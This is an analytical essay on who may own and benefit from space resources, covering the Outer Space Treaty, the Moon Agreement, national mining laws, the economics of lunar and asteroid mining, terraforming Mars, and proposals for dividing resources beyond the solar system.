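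The rule of non-appropriation, in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, bars countries from acquiring outer space or celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Even if NASA ran a base on the Moon for a century, the ground beneath it would not become American. Because the article mentions only "national" appropriation, some people have concluded that individuals may claim celestial bodies. Gregory Nemitz, an American, claimed the asteroid Eros and sent NASA a $20 parking bill after a probe landed there in 2001. NASA refused to pay, and American courts dismissed his lawsuit.

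Article VI is the best answer to Nemitz's argument. It makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires the "appropriate" country to authorise and supervise them. Since a government may not take the Moon itself, it may not license a company to do so. But the article does not specify which country is appropriate when a company has an office in Luxembourg, investors in Japan and a launch site in Florida, so a company has some freedom to choose a lenient supervisor.

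Under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, countries must act with "due regard" to each other's interests, avoid harmful contamination, and consult before doing anything that might seriously interfere with others' activities. The countries consulted have no right to veto the plan. Contamination would include spreading microbes on Mars, but probably not using up a resource.

### Whether a miner owns the ore

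The central dispute is whether Article II still applies to ore after someone has dug it up. In *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, a United Nations transcript from April 2026, the American delegation argues that it does not. On this reading, nobody may own the Moon, but a country or its licensed company may own what it removes, because Article I makes space free for use.

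The best support for this reading is that using a place normally means consuming something there. If astronauts could not own the water they melted from lunar ice, the freedom to use the Moon would be of little use. Past practice also supports it. The Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, which the United States treats as its property, and the Soviet Union and China have treated their own samples the same way. In 1993 Sotheby's sold a few specks of Soviet lunar soil for $442,500.

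Russia now defends the opposite reading. It told the UN meeting that resources are an integral part of outer space, so every rule that applies to space applies to them. Ore in the ground is part of the Moon, and it is hard to see why extracting it should change its legal status. A government also cannot give its citizens what it does not own. When the United States declares by law that a miner owns lunar ore, it arguably exercises the kind of authority over the Moon that Article II denies it. The samples prove little on this view, because the treaty protects scientific research separately and nobody was mining for profit.

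Defenders of the American reading often compare mining to fishing, since a crew owns the tuna it catches on the high seas even though nobody owns the sea. But several differences weaken the comparison. Ore is part of the Moon in a way that a tuna is not part of the ocean. Fish also reproduce, which ore does not, and a mine may occupy the same ground for decades, while a fishing boat moves on. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas lists fishing among the freedoms of the sea, and governments have since added duties to conserve fish stocks. The Outer Space Treaty has no clause that lists mining as a freedom.

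Nodules on the deep seabed are a closer match, and most countries accept that mining them requires the International Seabed Authority's permission. But countries needed a new treaty to establish that rule, which suggests that mining is allowed without one. The American reading therefore seems somewhat better for small amounts, because it gives the freedom to use space some meaning and fits what countries have done. It gets weaker as the amount grows, since taking nearly everything is hard to distinguish from appropriation "by means of use".

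Even if a company can own what it mines in space, that does not settle how to divide the gains. The Spanish crew owns its tuna and still pays tax on the income. Likewise, a company could own its platinum, and its government could still have a duty under Article I to share some of the proceeds.

### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979 is the only space treaty with a plan for sharing the benefits of space resources. Its Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and bars any country, company or person from owning those resources "in place". The parties must set up an international regime to govern mining when it is about to become feasible. One of the regime's purposes is to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that helped to explore the Moon. The same rules apply to asteroids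 and the other planets, but not to anything outside the solar system.

Article 11 does not set the size of any country's share. An agency applying it would have to weigh Uruguay's needs against the contribution of a country that had built landers for thirty years. The words "in place" are also compatible with the American argument, since they could mean that resources can be owned once they are removed, at least until the regime exists.

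The United States, Russia and China never joined the Moon Agreement. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012, gave notice in January 2023 and withdrew a year later, which left 17 parties. Saudi Arabia has since drafted its own rules for companies that extract space resources. Canada told the April meeting that "common heritage" has no legal meaning for countries outside the agreement. In its view, the Outer Space Treaty's phrase "province of all mankind" is a different idea, which opens space to everyone without making everyone a part-owner.

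### National laws and rival lunar programmes

Four countries have passed laws that let companies own the space resources they extract. The American act of 2015 entitles citizens who recover these resources commercially to possess, use and sell them, subject to the country's international obligations, and disclaims American ownership of any celestial body. Under Luxembourg's 2017 law, people can own space resources, and companies based in the country can obtain licences. The United Arab Emirates' 2019 law provides for permits to extract and trade resources. Under Japan's 2021 act, a licensed company owns the resources it takes possession of under an approved plan.

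None of the four makes companies share their income with other countries. If one country added such a duty, its mining companies could move to a country without one, much as investors can avoid a tax on capital by moving it abroad.

Countries also disagree about whether these laws are legitimate. Canada considers national rules a duty, because Article VI requires governments to supervise their companies. South Africa replied, in effect, that a national law cannot settle a question that states still dispute. Brazil's recent space law allows mining, but the government does not intend to write detailed rules until there is an international agreement.

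The United States has gathered support for its reading through the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that it and seven other countries signed in 2020. Signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. They also accept safety zones, areas around an operation in which others should give notice and coordinate. *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026) reports the 77th signature, on 19 October, up from the 61 that the American delegation counted in April, according to another United Nations transcript. These signatures carry some legal weight, because lawyers interpret a treaty partly by how its parties apply it. But only two-fifths of the UN's members have signed, and Russia and China are not among them.

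China and Russia lead a rival project, the International Lunar Research Station, which they plan to build near the Moon's south pole by about 2035. Their partners include Pakistan, Egypt, South Africa and Venezuela. Joining the project does not commit these countries to a common interpretation of the treaty, and Thailand and Senegal have joined both camps. China's position is less strict than Russia's. China endorses non-appropriation, but it has submitted draft text to the UN on how to reconcile that rule with the freedom to use resources, and it wants to explore a register of mining operations.

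### The UN working group

The UN's space committee has 110 members and decides by consensus. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the committee gave a working group a five-year plan that ends in 2027. The group must study the existing law, draft "initial recommended principles", and suggest next steps, which may include rules on benefit sharing. The General Assembly could then adopt the principles as a resolution, which would not be legally binding.

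In April 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland, said a consolidated draft would follow by early September, with up to six more meetings from 24 September, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing discussion. The aim is consensus by 2027.

The 2025 drafts left the hardest questions open. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) separates text that has general support from clauses that do not. The disputed clauses include the statement that extraction is not inherently appropriation, the right to declare safety zones, and the possibility of later rules for sharing benefits or handing over part of what miners extract. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) notes that the extraction clause still lacked common support that October. In *Space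 Resource Activities in the UN*, Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025) expect the principles to attract wide support without removing the fundamental disagreements. This is plausible, since governments can easily accept a document that leaves their rights unchanged. Britain wants the principles to use "should" instead of "shall" throughout, to make clear that they create no obligations.

Most delegations in April asked for less than a binding duty to share:

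| Country or group | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries | A possible international instrument on commercial activities, which would take developing countries' interests into account |
| Colombia | Shared benefits, and international rules that penalise bad practices by governments or companies |
| African Group | An agreed framework for cooperation that increases the sharing of benefits |
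| Brazil | More discussion of every sharing mechanism proposed so far |
| Greece | Inspiration from existing bodies, including the International Seabed Authority |
| United Kingdom | Cooperation and technology transfer only when voluntary |
| United States | No new binding agreements, and no talks on sharing before large-scale extraction |

The African Group's position comes from the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting. The G77 and Colombia came closest to asking for binding rules, but neither proposed a formula or a minimum share. The parties to the Moon Agreement have formally gone further, because they are already bound to set up a sharing regime. Yet two of them, Australia and the Netherlands, supported recommended principles in April, and the Netherlands preferred to regulate exploration first and exploitation gradually.

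The American delegation called it "counterproductive" to discuss sharing before anyone knows what mining will yield. Delaying the talks until mining produces income favours the countries that expect to mine, although a badly chosen royalty could stop the industry before it starts.

### A tonne of lunar ice

Suppose an American company digs a tonne of ice from a dark crater near the Moon's south pole and sells it to NASA as rocket fuel. The United States must license and supervise the company, and American law makes the company the owner of the ice. Artemis signatories would probably accept the sale. Germany is more cautious about large-scale mining, but it told the April meeting that limited use of resources for a mission is well grounded in the treaty. Russia might dispute the company's ownership, but a tonne is a tiny share of the ice at the poles, which some estimates put at hundreds of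 millions of tonnes.

The harder question is who may use the crater. If the company declares a safety zone with a one-kilometre radius, it asks others to keep clear of about three square kilometres. A Chinese team could cite its right of free access, while the company could cite the duty not to interfere. The treaty requires the two governments to consult but has no rule for deciding between them if they fail to agree.

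Good sites on the Moon are scarce, so first possession could decide who gets them even if the law never recognises it. *The peaks of eternal light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) discusses a few lunar ridges that get almost constant sunlight and cover only about one square kilometre in total. It describes a hypothetical solar telescope on one of these peaks that works only if nobody disturbs it. Its operator would keep everyone else off the peak without claiming any land. Colombia warned in April of this sort of de facto appropriation by those with the greatest capacity.

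### An asteroid used up

If a company mined an asteroid ten metres across, weighing about 1,000 tonnes, until nothing was left, then on the American reading it would own each load of rock after removing it but would never own the asteroid. After the last load, however, the asteroid would be gone and the company would own everything it was made of. The comparison with fishing fails here, because the ocean would remain even if a fisher caught every tuna.

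The treaty does not define a celestial body, so it sets no size at which protection begins. A defender could reasonably reply that a ten-metre rock is too small to count, since a farmer in Kansas could own the same rock if it fell on their land as a meteorite. But the same company could move on to larger asteroids and eventually to Ceres, which contains roughly a third of the material in the main asteroid belt.

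Freeland and Ahmed's draft is inconsistent about the destruction of celestial bodies. One clause, which lacks common support, would require countries to avoid it. Yet the more widely supported part already calls for miners to restore mined areas to their original condition, which is impossible if they have consumed the whole asteroid. They would presumably be excused by the words "to the greatest extent practicable". The draft also suggests that governments might later write different rules for different types of celestial body, which could allow companies to use up small asteroids while protecting large ones.

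### Most of the Sun's light

A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would go far beyond what the negotiators of 1967 had in mind. Whether sunlight counts as a resource is itself unsettled. Russia counts energy and radiation as resources, while a disputed phrase in the draft principles would exclude solar energy. Satellites have run on sunlight since 1958, and nobody calls that appropriation. Sunlight also fits the comparison with fishing better than ore does, because the Sun replaces whatever anyone collects.

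The law is harder to apply at large scale, because a complete swarm of solar collectors would leave almost no light for others, while a single collector leaves plenty. Other countries could argue that the swarm's owner had appropriated the Sun's output by using it, and had denied them the equal freedom they have under Article I. The owner could answer that everyone had been free to build first. Neither Article I nor Article II specifies what fraction of the light a country may take.

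Earth itself need not go dark. Suppose that the collectors orbit at half Earth's distance from the Sun, d. To keep Earth in full sunlight all year, they would have to leave open a band around the plane of Earth's orbit. The Sun's radius is about 0.47% of d, so at half that distance the band must extend about 0.23% of d above and below the plane. For a sphere of radius r and a band of half-height h, the open fraction is:

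(2πr × 2h) / 4πr² = h / r = 0.0023d / 0.5d ≈ 0.5%

The owner could therefore collect 99.5% of the Sun's light without shading Earth. But nearly all the energy would end up as waste heat. If that heat spread evenly in all directions, Earth would receive almost twice as much energy as it does now, enough to make it uninhabitable. The owner would have to direct the heat away from Earth.

The law is clearer about this danger than about who may collect the light, but it still has gaps. Article IX covers harm to Earth's environment only when it results from bringing in "extraterrestrial matter", and heat is not matter. Article VII makes a country liable for damage caused by objects it launches, but factories in space might build the collectors from asteroid metal, in which case nobody would have launched them from Earth. A country threatened by the heat could still rely on the general duty of states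 not to cause serious harm across borders, so it would have a much stronger case than a country that only wanted some of the light.

A country that objected would also have no court certain to hear its case. The Outer Space Treaty created no court, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both countries have accepted its authority. Any party may leave the treaty on one year's notice, so a country building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could withdraw long before finishing it. Many lawyers believe that non-appropriation has become customary law, which binds even countries outside the treaty, but a country that controlled most of the Sun's energy could probably ignore a judgment based on custom too.

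## Who would gain from industry and terraforming in the solar system

A dispute over who owns space resources matters only if extracting them is profitable, and so far it is not. GAO's *Moon Mining* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's auditors, reports that no equipment has yet worked in an actual lunar mine. In March 2025 NASA tested a drill on the Moon, but the vehicle carrying it fell on its side in a crater. A mine would also need its own power, water and roads before it could produce anything.

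### What the materials are worth

Lunar ice is valuable only because it is already in space. A rocket from Earth has to burn fuel to lift its own fuel, so a refuelling station near the Moon would save a great deal, as the Australian Academy of Science's *Mining the Moon* explains. The most anyone on the Moon would pay for a kilogram of ice is therefore the cost of sending a kilogram of water from Earth. To get from low orbit to the lunar surface, a rocket must change its speed by about 5.9 kilometres a second. If its exhaust leaves at 3.7 kilometres a second, the mass it needs in orbit for each kilogram it lands is:

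e^(5.9 / 3.7) ≈ 4.9 kilograms

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* puts the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy at under $1,500, and says the company hopes to reach about $10. A drop from $1,500 to $10 would cut the launch cost of landing a kilogram on the Moon from about $7,400 to about $50, not counting the lander. This would make a lunar mine affordable but its ice much less valuable, because water could be shipped from Earth for less. The main customers would be space agencies with bases on the Moon, so most of the savings would go to taxpayers in a few countries.

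Metals mined from asteroids would have to come back to Earth to find many buyers. Platinum cost $1,376 an ounce, or about $44 a gram, on 3 December, according to Yicai's *现货铂金涨近3%* (2026). NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission spent about $1.2 billion, or nearly $10 million a gram, to bring back 122 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023. A mining company would carry far more and do less science, but its cost per gram would have to be some 200,000 times lower to break even, even if it brought back pure platinum. Copper costs around one cent a gram, so copper exporters such as Chile and Zambia have little to fear from asteroid mining.

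Helium-3, a gas that cools quantum computers, is a better prospect. It costs about $20 million a kilogram, according to Scientific American. The world makes a few kilograms a year, while the Moon's surface may hold a billion kilograms. At today's price that stock would be worth $20 quadrillion, or about 180 times the world's yearly output, so the price could not last if much of it were sold. The gas is also thinly spread. The BBC's *What is Helium-3 and could we get it from the moon?* reports that a miner might have to process hundreds of thousands of tonnes of lunar soil for each kilogram. If it took 200,000 tonnes, each tonne of soil would yield $100 worth of helium-3 at today's price, which would have to pay for digging, heating and the trip home.

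The American company Interlune wants to extract several dozen kilograms of helium-3 a year, according to heise online's *Interlune*. This is many times the present supply, so the price would fall unless demand for quantum computers grew as fast. GAO says one company has reported almost $500 million in purchase agreements and government contracts for future helium-3, enough to buy about 25 kilograms at today's price. Interlune declined to give the BBC its cost estimates.

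Other ventures are also at an early stage. Interlune raised $5 million in September for lunar infrastructure (Boyle 2026, *Interlune raises $5M for initiatives that go beyond mining the moon*). The Japanese company ispace has booked room for 1,100 pounds of cargo on a flight to the Moon aboard Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket (Dinner 2026, *Japanese company books 1,100 pounds of cargo space on SpaceX Starship mission*). AstroForge, which hopes to mine platinum, lost contact with its first deep-space probe in 2025 and has been preparing another to land on an asteroid.

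### A large shipment of platinum

In *Will AstroForge Collapse the PGM Market?*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) model what would happen if AstroForge succeeded at mining asteroids. At first the industry's profits rise eightfold, because the new miners have low costs and still sell at the old price. Investors then pay for more missions until the price of platinum-group metals falls from $60 million a tonne to $11 million and mines on Earth close. The result depends on an assumed cost of $10 to $12 million a tonne, which reflects the profit margin AstroForge hopes for, and no mission has come close to that cost.

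A simpler example shows who would gain and lose. According to EconoTimes' *WPIC Forecasts a 2027 Platinum Deficit as Investment Demand Rebounds* (2026), the world will want about 7.7 million ounces of platinum next year, or 240 tonnes. Suppose that Earth supplies all of it at $44 million a tonne, and that a company starts landing another 120 tonnes a year. Suppose also that buyers take about 5% more when the price falls by 10%. While Earth's mines keep producing, the new price is:

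$44 million × (240 / 360)² ≈ $20 million a tonne

Sellers on Earth lose about $5.9 billion a year. Buyers gain that $5.9 billion, plus about $1.2 billion from uses that were too expensive before. The asteroid company takes in $2.3 billion and must pay its costs from that. Unless those costs are very high, the world as a whole is better off, but mostly because carmakers, factories and jewellery customers pay less.

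South Africa accounted for 120 of the 170 tonnes mined in 2024, by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures. It would lose about $2.9 billion a year, or 0.7% of its GDP. Zimbabwe mined only 19 tonnes but would lose about 1% of its much smaller GDP. Many mines could not stay open at $20 million a tonne. The price would recover somewhat as they closed, but their workers would lose their jobs.

The example also shows why headline values for asteroids are misleading. The Harvard International Review's *Economics of the Stars* mentions asteroids with more than $50 billion of platinum, which is about 1,100 tonnes at today's price. Selling that much at 120 tonnes a year would take more than nine years and bring in about $22 billion. Selling faster would not help much, because the company's yearly revenue could never exceed about $2.6 billion while Earth's mines kept producing. A company with no competitors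 in space would therefore have reason to hold platinum back, and buyers would gain less.

Buyers gain enough to compensate South Africa and still be better off, but no institution exists to collect the money from them. A 30% royalty on the asteroid company would raise about $700 million a year, a quarter of South Africa's loss. *Asteroid Mining and the Market for Platinum, a speculative analysis* (Kieck, 2021) finds that the effect on the market depends on how quickly asteroid miners can move from small asteroids to larger ones. The first shipments would probably be too small to move the price, which would give governments some years to help miners on Earth find other work.

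### Power and computers in orbit

Energy could be worth more than metals because a computer in orbit can run on sunlight and send only data back to Earth. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Google plans to test AI chips on two satellites in 2027, and Chinese companies launched the first satellites of a computing network in 2025.

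Launch prices will largely determine whether orbital data centres pay. Suppose each kilowatt of computing needs 20 kilograms of panels, radiators and other equipment, and a satellite lasts five years. At $1,500 a kilogram, launch costs $6,000 per kilowatt for each year of use. On Earth, a kilowatt of electricity for a year costs about $700 at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The launch cost falls to $800 a year at $200 a kilogram, and to $40 at $10 a kilogram. The satellites would also cost more to build than solar panels on the ground and would be hard to repair. Orbital data centres therefore look like a poor investment at today's prices, but a good one if SpaceX gets anywhere near its target launch price.

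Putting data centres in orbit would benefit people who would otherwise live beside them, since computers in orbit use no local water or power. Astronomers would lose part of their view of the sky. Countries such as Kenya that hope to earn money by hosting data centres would lose potential income, because satellite operators would not pay them for land or electricity. The country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it and can tax its owner. Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) introduces a discussion of why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. If so, most of the income and nearly all of the tax would go to the United States.

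### Whether a short lead could become permanent

William MacAskill's worry in Forethought's essay, that a brief lead in technology could become permanent in space, depends on how fast industry there doubles. Suppose that two countries build solar collectors from asteroids, starting from the same size and doubling equally fast, but one starts earlier by a time L. If industry doubles every D years, the leader is always ahead by the same ratio, 2^(L/D). When all the sunlight or material has an owner, growth stops and the shares become fixed. The leader's share is then:

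2^(L/D) / (2^(L/D) + 1)

| Leader's head start | Time for industry to double | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 year | 54% |
| 1 year | 1 year | 67% |
| 1 year | 3 months | 94% |
| 1 year | 1 month | 99.98% |

A three-month lead, about the gap between the best open and closed AI models, would hardly matter if industry doubled once a year, but would be decisive if it doubled every week. A lead this short would therefore be decisive only if growth were extremely fast or being first brought some further advantage.

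The first country to arrive can take the best orbits, gain experience sooner and build with material already in space. Solar collectors close to the Sun also shade those farther out. The leader could also shut others out deliberately, and the discussion in Forethought's newsletter considers whether the United States could do this with its planned space-based interceptors. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, blinding them with lasers or attacking launch sites. Avi Parrack, one of the two speakers, expects the United States to build the ability to shut others out but not to use it.

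The main counter-argument is that a lead on Earth would decide which country dominates before space resources could. Machines that can copy themselves on an asteroid can presumably do so on Earth, where roads, power lines and spare parts already exist. Humanity's energy use could double six times from today's level, a 64-fold increase, before it reached 1% of the sunlight that falls on Earth. A country that grew that much while its rivals stood still would not need asteroids to dominate them, and it could also prevent their launches.

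This seems right if one country is far ahead in AI and industry. It is less convincing if two countries are close, as the United States and China are now. If China pulled ahead in factories on Earth while the United States held most of the world's rockets, access to space could decide the outcome. Even the prospect of this gives each government something to bargain with. For example, the United States could offer to limit its industry in space in return for limits on Chinese robots. Such a deal would be easier to check than a limit on AI software, because other countries can see rocket launches.

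### Remaking Mars

Terraforming means changing a planet so that life from Earth can survive there. Mars is the usual candidate, although its average temperature is about −60 °C and its air pressure is about 6 millibars, compared with about 1,000 on Earth.

The traditional plan for warming Mars was to release carbon dioxide from its polar caps and soil to trap heat. In 2018 the planetary scientists Bruce Jakosky and Christopher Edwards estimated that people could realistically release enough for a pressure of about 20 millibars, which would warm the planet by less than 10 °C. Keeping water liquid would take about 60 °C of warming and perhaps fifty times as much carbon dioxide. Most of the carbon dioxide Mars once had has escaped into space or lies in minerals too deep or too scattered to use.

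A 2024 proposal by Samaneh Ansari, Edwin Kite and colleagues avoids this shortage. Factories on Mars would make metal rods about 9 micrometres long, roughly the size of fine glitter, and release them into the air, where they would trap heat escaping from the ground. In the researchers' climate models, releasing 30 litres of rods a second warms Mars by more than 30 °C, enough for ice to start melting in some places in summer. If the rods were aluminium, this would take about 2.6 million tonnes of the metal a year, about 3 to 4% of Earth's current production. That is far too much to ship from Earth, but a self-replicating industry could make it.

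Melting the ice on Mars would not make its air breathable. Below about 60 millibars, water boils at body temperature, so a person needs a pressure suit. Mars also has toxic soil, and its surface gets about 50 times as much radiation as people receive on Earth, according to 80,000 Hours. In *The Case for Mars Terraforming Research* (2025), Erika DeBenedictis and colleagues describe warming the planet first and then introducing hardy microbes. Plants and enough oxygen for people would follow centuries later at the earliest. They argue for research now because cheaper rockets, new warming methods and better biology have made the old studies out of date, and they want the results before anyone decides whether to go ahead.

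Opponents might reply that research creates momentum, since people who have spent their careers on a project usually want to see it happen. But studies could also show that the plan fails, and scientists can do most of the research in laboratories on Earth. They could also run small experiments on Mars. Robin Wordsworth and colleagues calculated in 2019 that a layer of silica aerogel two or three centimetres thick could keep the Martian ground beneath it above freezing. Covering a few square kilometres would be enough to learn whether crops can grow there, and people could remove the layer afterwards.

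### Who pays and who loses

Private investors would not pay for benefits that arrive in 500 years, so the money would have to come from taxpayers or from rich people who want a second home for humanity whatever the return. The rods that warm Mars would fall out of the air within about ten years, so factories would have to keep replacing them indefinitely to stop the planet from freezing again. Future Martians would have to pay for this upkeep, much as the Dutch pay to maintain their dykes.

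Settlers and their descendants would receive most of the benefit of terraforming Mars. People on Earth might gain some security, since a catastrophe on one planet could spare the other, but only once the Mars settlement can survive without supplies from Earth. Shelters on Earth would protect more people sooner and at a much lower cost.

Scientists would lose the most if terraforming Mars began too early. In 2025 NASA reported that a rock drilled by its Perseverance rover has spots that microbes might have made, though chemistry without life could also explain them. If life began separately on Mars, it is probably common in the universe, and there may be no other way to learn this for a very long time. Microbes from Earth could eat the evidence or be mistaken for it. A careful survey would reduce this danger but not remove it, because even many lifeless samples would not prove that nothing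 lives several kilometres down.

Native life might also matter for its own sake. Carl Sagan thought that people should leave Mars alone if it has any life, even microbes. The NASA scientist Christopher McKay has argued that people should instead help such life flourish, which might mean warming the planet without bringing in anything from Earth. Even people who value only beings that can feel have reason to wait, since an unknown form of life could be useful in medicine and nobody can recreate it once it is gone.

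The case for terraforming Mars is much stronger if the planet is lifeless, because forests would replace bare rock. Robert Sparrow objected in 1999 that wanting to remake a whole planet shows arrogance and blindness to its beauty. This objection is hard to weigh against millions of good lives. A more practical objection is that living on a planet wastes material. With ten tonnes of material per square metre of floor, rotating habitats with the same total mass as Mars could provide over 400,000 times its surface area. Asteroids could supply more than enough material for the first habitats, so Mars could stay as it is.

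### Whether remaking a planet means taking it

Nozick asked how much of Mars an astronaut would come to own by clearing a plot there. Terraforming avoids this question because it changes the whole surface. On Locke's theory, this might give the terraformer an unusually strong claim, but it would leave no other Mars for anyone else to claim.

Defenders could answer that warming a planet excludes nobody. Someone who cleans a polluted harbour does not come to own it, and other people's ships may still come in. If anyone could land on the warmer Mars and settle there, the terraformer would have given something away. This answer is good as long as the terraformer does not control whether the planet stays warm. But whoever runs the factories can threaten to let it freeze, and settlers who depend on the warmth would have to accept their terms.

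The answer also leaves out people who wanted Mars to stay as it was. A tenant may paint the walls of a house, but only the owner may decide to knock it down, even if the plan is to build a better one and open it to everybody. A country that terraformed Mars without asking would be making an owner's decision about a planet that no country may own. That seems close enough to appropriation to require other countries' consent, whether or not a court would call it that.

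### Rules for the solar system

Licences with royalties would suit ordinary mining. Saletta, in *Could space mining benefit everyone?*, proposes an international body that would license companies and charge them a royalty on production. The royalties would go into a fund that paid every adult on Earth a yearly dividend, as Alaska has done for its residents with oil money since 1982. In 2015 each Alaskan received $2,072. Companies already pay such royalties on public land, so they would not need a new business model.

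The payments would be tiny at first. A 10% royalty on the platinum company's $2.3 billion in sales would come to about 4 cents for each of the world's 5.8 billion adults, less than the cost of sending it. Paying every adult $100 a year at the same rate would require $5.8 trillion in annual sales, about 5% of world output. It would make sense to let the fund grow for decades before paying individuals, or to compensate mineral exporters first.

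Royalties do not prevent one company from taking all the best sites, so claims to scarce places such as the sunlit lunar ridges also need to be capped. Rules could limit how much of a site each country may hold and cancel unused claims. Martin Elvis and Tony Milligan proposed in 2019 that people use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's material and leave the rest as wilderness. They chose one-eighth because it is only three doublings from the whole. If the space economy doubled every 20 years, people would have 60 years to change course after reaching the limit, but only three years if AI made it double every year. Capping how fast each country's space industry may grow would therefore be safer than capping its final size.

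Shared infrastructure would help countries that cannot afford a whole lunar base. The first company to build a landing pad and a power station beside an icy crater will in practice control the crater. If several governments paid for the pad and the station together and charged every user the same price, as Intelsat did for telephone circuits, a small Kenyan or Peruvian team could buy power instead of building a reactor. Sharing would also give operators less to fight over, which is important because no court is certain to hear their disputes. China and the United States are unlikely to share a base, but they could at least agree on common plugs, landing rules and rescue procedures.

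A moratorium would do the most to prevent a permanent lead, since nobody could take large amounts of resources. Forethought's essay suggests that restrictions could take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept this more readily than an immediate ban because it would not restrict them now. But the trigger needs a careful definition, because growth in satellite services such as television could set off a ban meant for asteroid mining. One per cent of world output is about $1.1 trillion, and 80,000 Hours cites a forecast that the private space industry, which is mostly satellites, could pass $1 trillion by 2040. If the space economy doubled every year, it would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's to matching it in under seven years, which is less time than most treaties take to negotiate. Countries would therefore have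 to agree on the details before the trigger was reached, and on when the ban would end.

Terraforming a planet or using up the only asteroid of its kind should require other countries' consent, because paying them royalties would not undo the change. Approval might require three-quarters of all countries, representing three-quarters of the world's people, since a unanimity rule would let any one country block a project forever. China and India could then stop a project together but not separately. The vote could come only after a survey for native life and a small trial, and the permission could lapse after 20 years. Delay would do little harm compared with an irreversible mistake, since Mars could still be terraformed a century later. The rule would also be easier to enforce than a limit on mining. If a country went ahead without permission, the others would have years to object, and Mars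 would cool again once the factories warming it stopped. Nobody could remove microbes released there, however, so any ban would have to cover them from the first landing.

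## How to allocate resources beyond the solar system

Some writers think the decision about who should own other stars could come this century, even though Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, would take more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest one. Superintelligence might design self-copying probes that travel at close to the speed of light, and whoever sent them first could keep whatever the probes reached almost indefinitely. 80,000 Hours thinks nearly all of humanity's future could lie beyond Earth, though it finds it less clear how to make a difference on this issue than in other areas it recommends.

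Governments have divided up places they knew almost nothing about. Columbus returned from the Caribbean in March 1493, and by June 1494 Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line that split the non-Christian world between them. They had no map of the Americas, and Columbus believed he had reached Asia. Brazilians speak Portuguese today largely because of where the line fell. But France and England never accepted it and later took much of North America, so the division lasted only where Spain and Portugal could defend it. A division of the stars might last much longer, because a settled star may be easier to defend than to conquer.

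On 3 November President Trump proclaimed an American aspiration to settle the solar system "and beyond", according to *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”* (Smith, 2026). That aspiration falls well short of claiming a star, which the principle of non-appropriation would forbid.

### One person's share

The reachable universe contains about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way, so it can count as 20 billion galaxies of that size. Divided among 8 billion people, this gives:

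20 billion / 8 billion = 2.5 galaxies each

A rough price follows from what people own now. The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion. If buyers valued all the galaxies together as highly as everything on Earth, one galaxy would cost:

$500 trillion / 20 billion = $25,000

Counting only the $260 trillion in assets that investors can readily buy and sell gives a price of $13,000 per galaxy. If a few buyers got every galaxy for under 1% of the world's assets, or less than $250 per galaxy, a later government would probably cancel the sale as unfair. A rough but reasonable guess is therefore between $250 and $25,000. People who want to spend their lives on Earth may place no value on a galaxy five billion light years away.

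Distance also affects what an owner can do with a galaxy. A shipment back to Earth has to cover the distance a second time, so it can come only from galaxies within half the maximum range of 16.5 billion light years. That region contains an eighth of the reachable volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. Nothing sent from the other 17.5 billion could ever reach Earth, so their owners could benefit only by going there or by caring about what happens there without ever hearing of it.

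### Claims that people can sell

The epilogue to *AI 2040* and a supplement called the Space Governance Plan propose a way to divide resources beyond the solar system. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Plan A forecasters kept the proposal out of their main text because they worried that auctions for galaxies would put off officials in Washington.

Under the proposal, people in general would receive claims to distant resources, which they could trade for assets on Earth after a waiting period. The supplement describes this restriction as somewhat paternalistic. A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* puts each person's expected claim at one ten-billionth of everything within reach, or about two galaxies. A tenth of the resources would go to those who had behaved altruistically. The supplement also discusses distributing only 10% of the resources now, another 10% in a century, another 10%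 in a millennium and so on.

Someone who would rather have a bigger house than two galaxies could sell the galaxies to a buyer who wants them more, and both would gain. According to the epilogue, such sales would leave wealthy people in control of much of space, but this would be acceptable because even the poorest would be rich by today's standards.

How far ownership would become concentrated depends on the price. The world's billionaires, of whom there are more than 3,000, own at least $16 trillion:

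| Price of a galaxy | Cost of all 20 billion | Share that $16 trillion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $500 trillion | 3% |
| $2,500 | $50 trillion | 32% |
| $250 | $5 trillion | All of them, with $11 trillion left over |

The reader who estimated the size of each claim doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of holders. That is true if claims sell at the top of the price range, but not if they sell at the bottom. The price could easily end up near the bottom if billions of people tried to sell in the same year.

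Something similar happened in Russia, where in 1992 the government began giving every citizen a voucher, with a face value of 10,000 roubles, to exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation had wiped out most people's savings, few could judge what the companies were worth, and many sold their vouchers for less than $20. Within a decade a small group controlled much of the country's industry. The vouchers were only part of the cause, because in 1995 the government also let bankers rig the auctions through which they acquired several of the most valuable companies. But the case shows that an equal distribution can disappear quickly when people need cash and don't know the value of what they are selling.

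People in the Plan A scenario would need cash less than the Russians did, because of their large dividends, but they would know even less about what they were selling. A waiting period would help if it were long enough for people to learn what a galaxy is good for, which could take decades.

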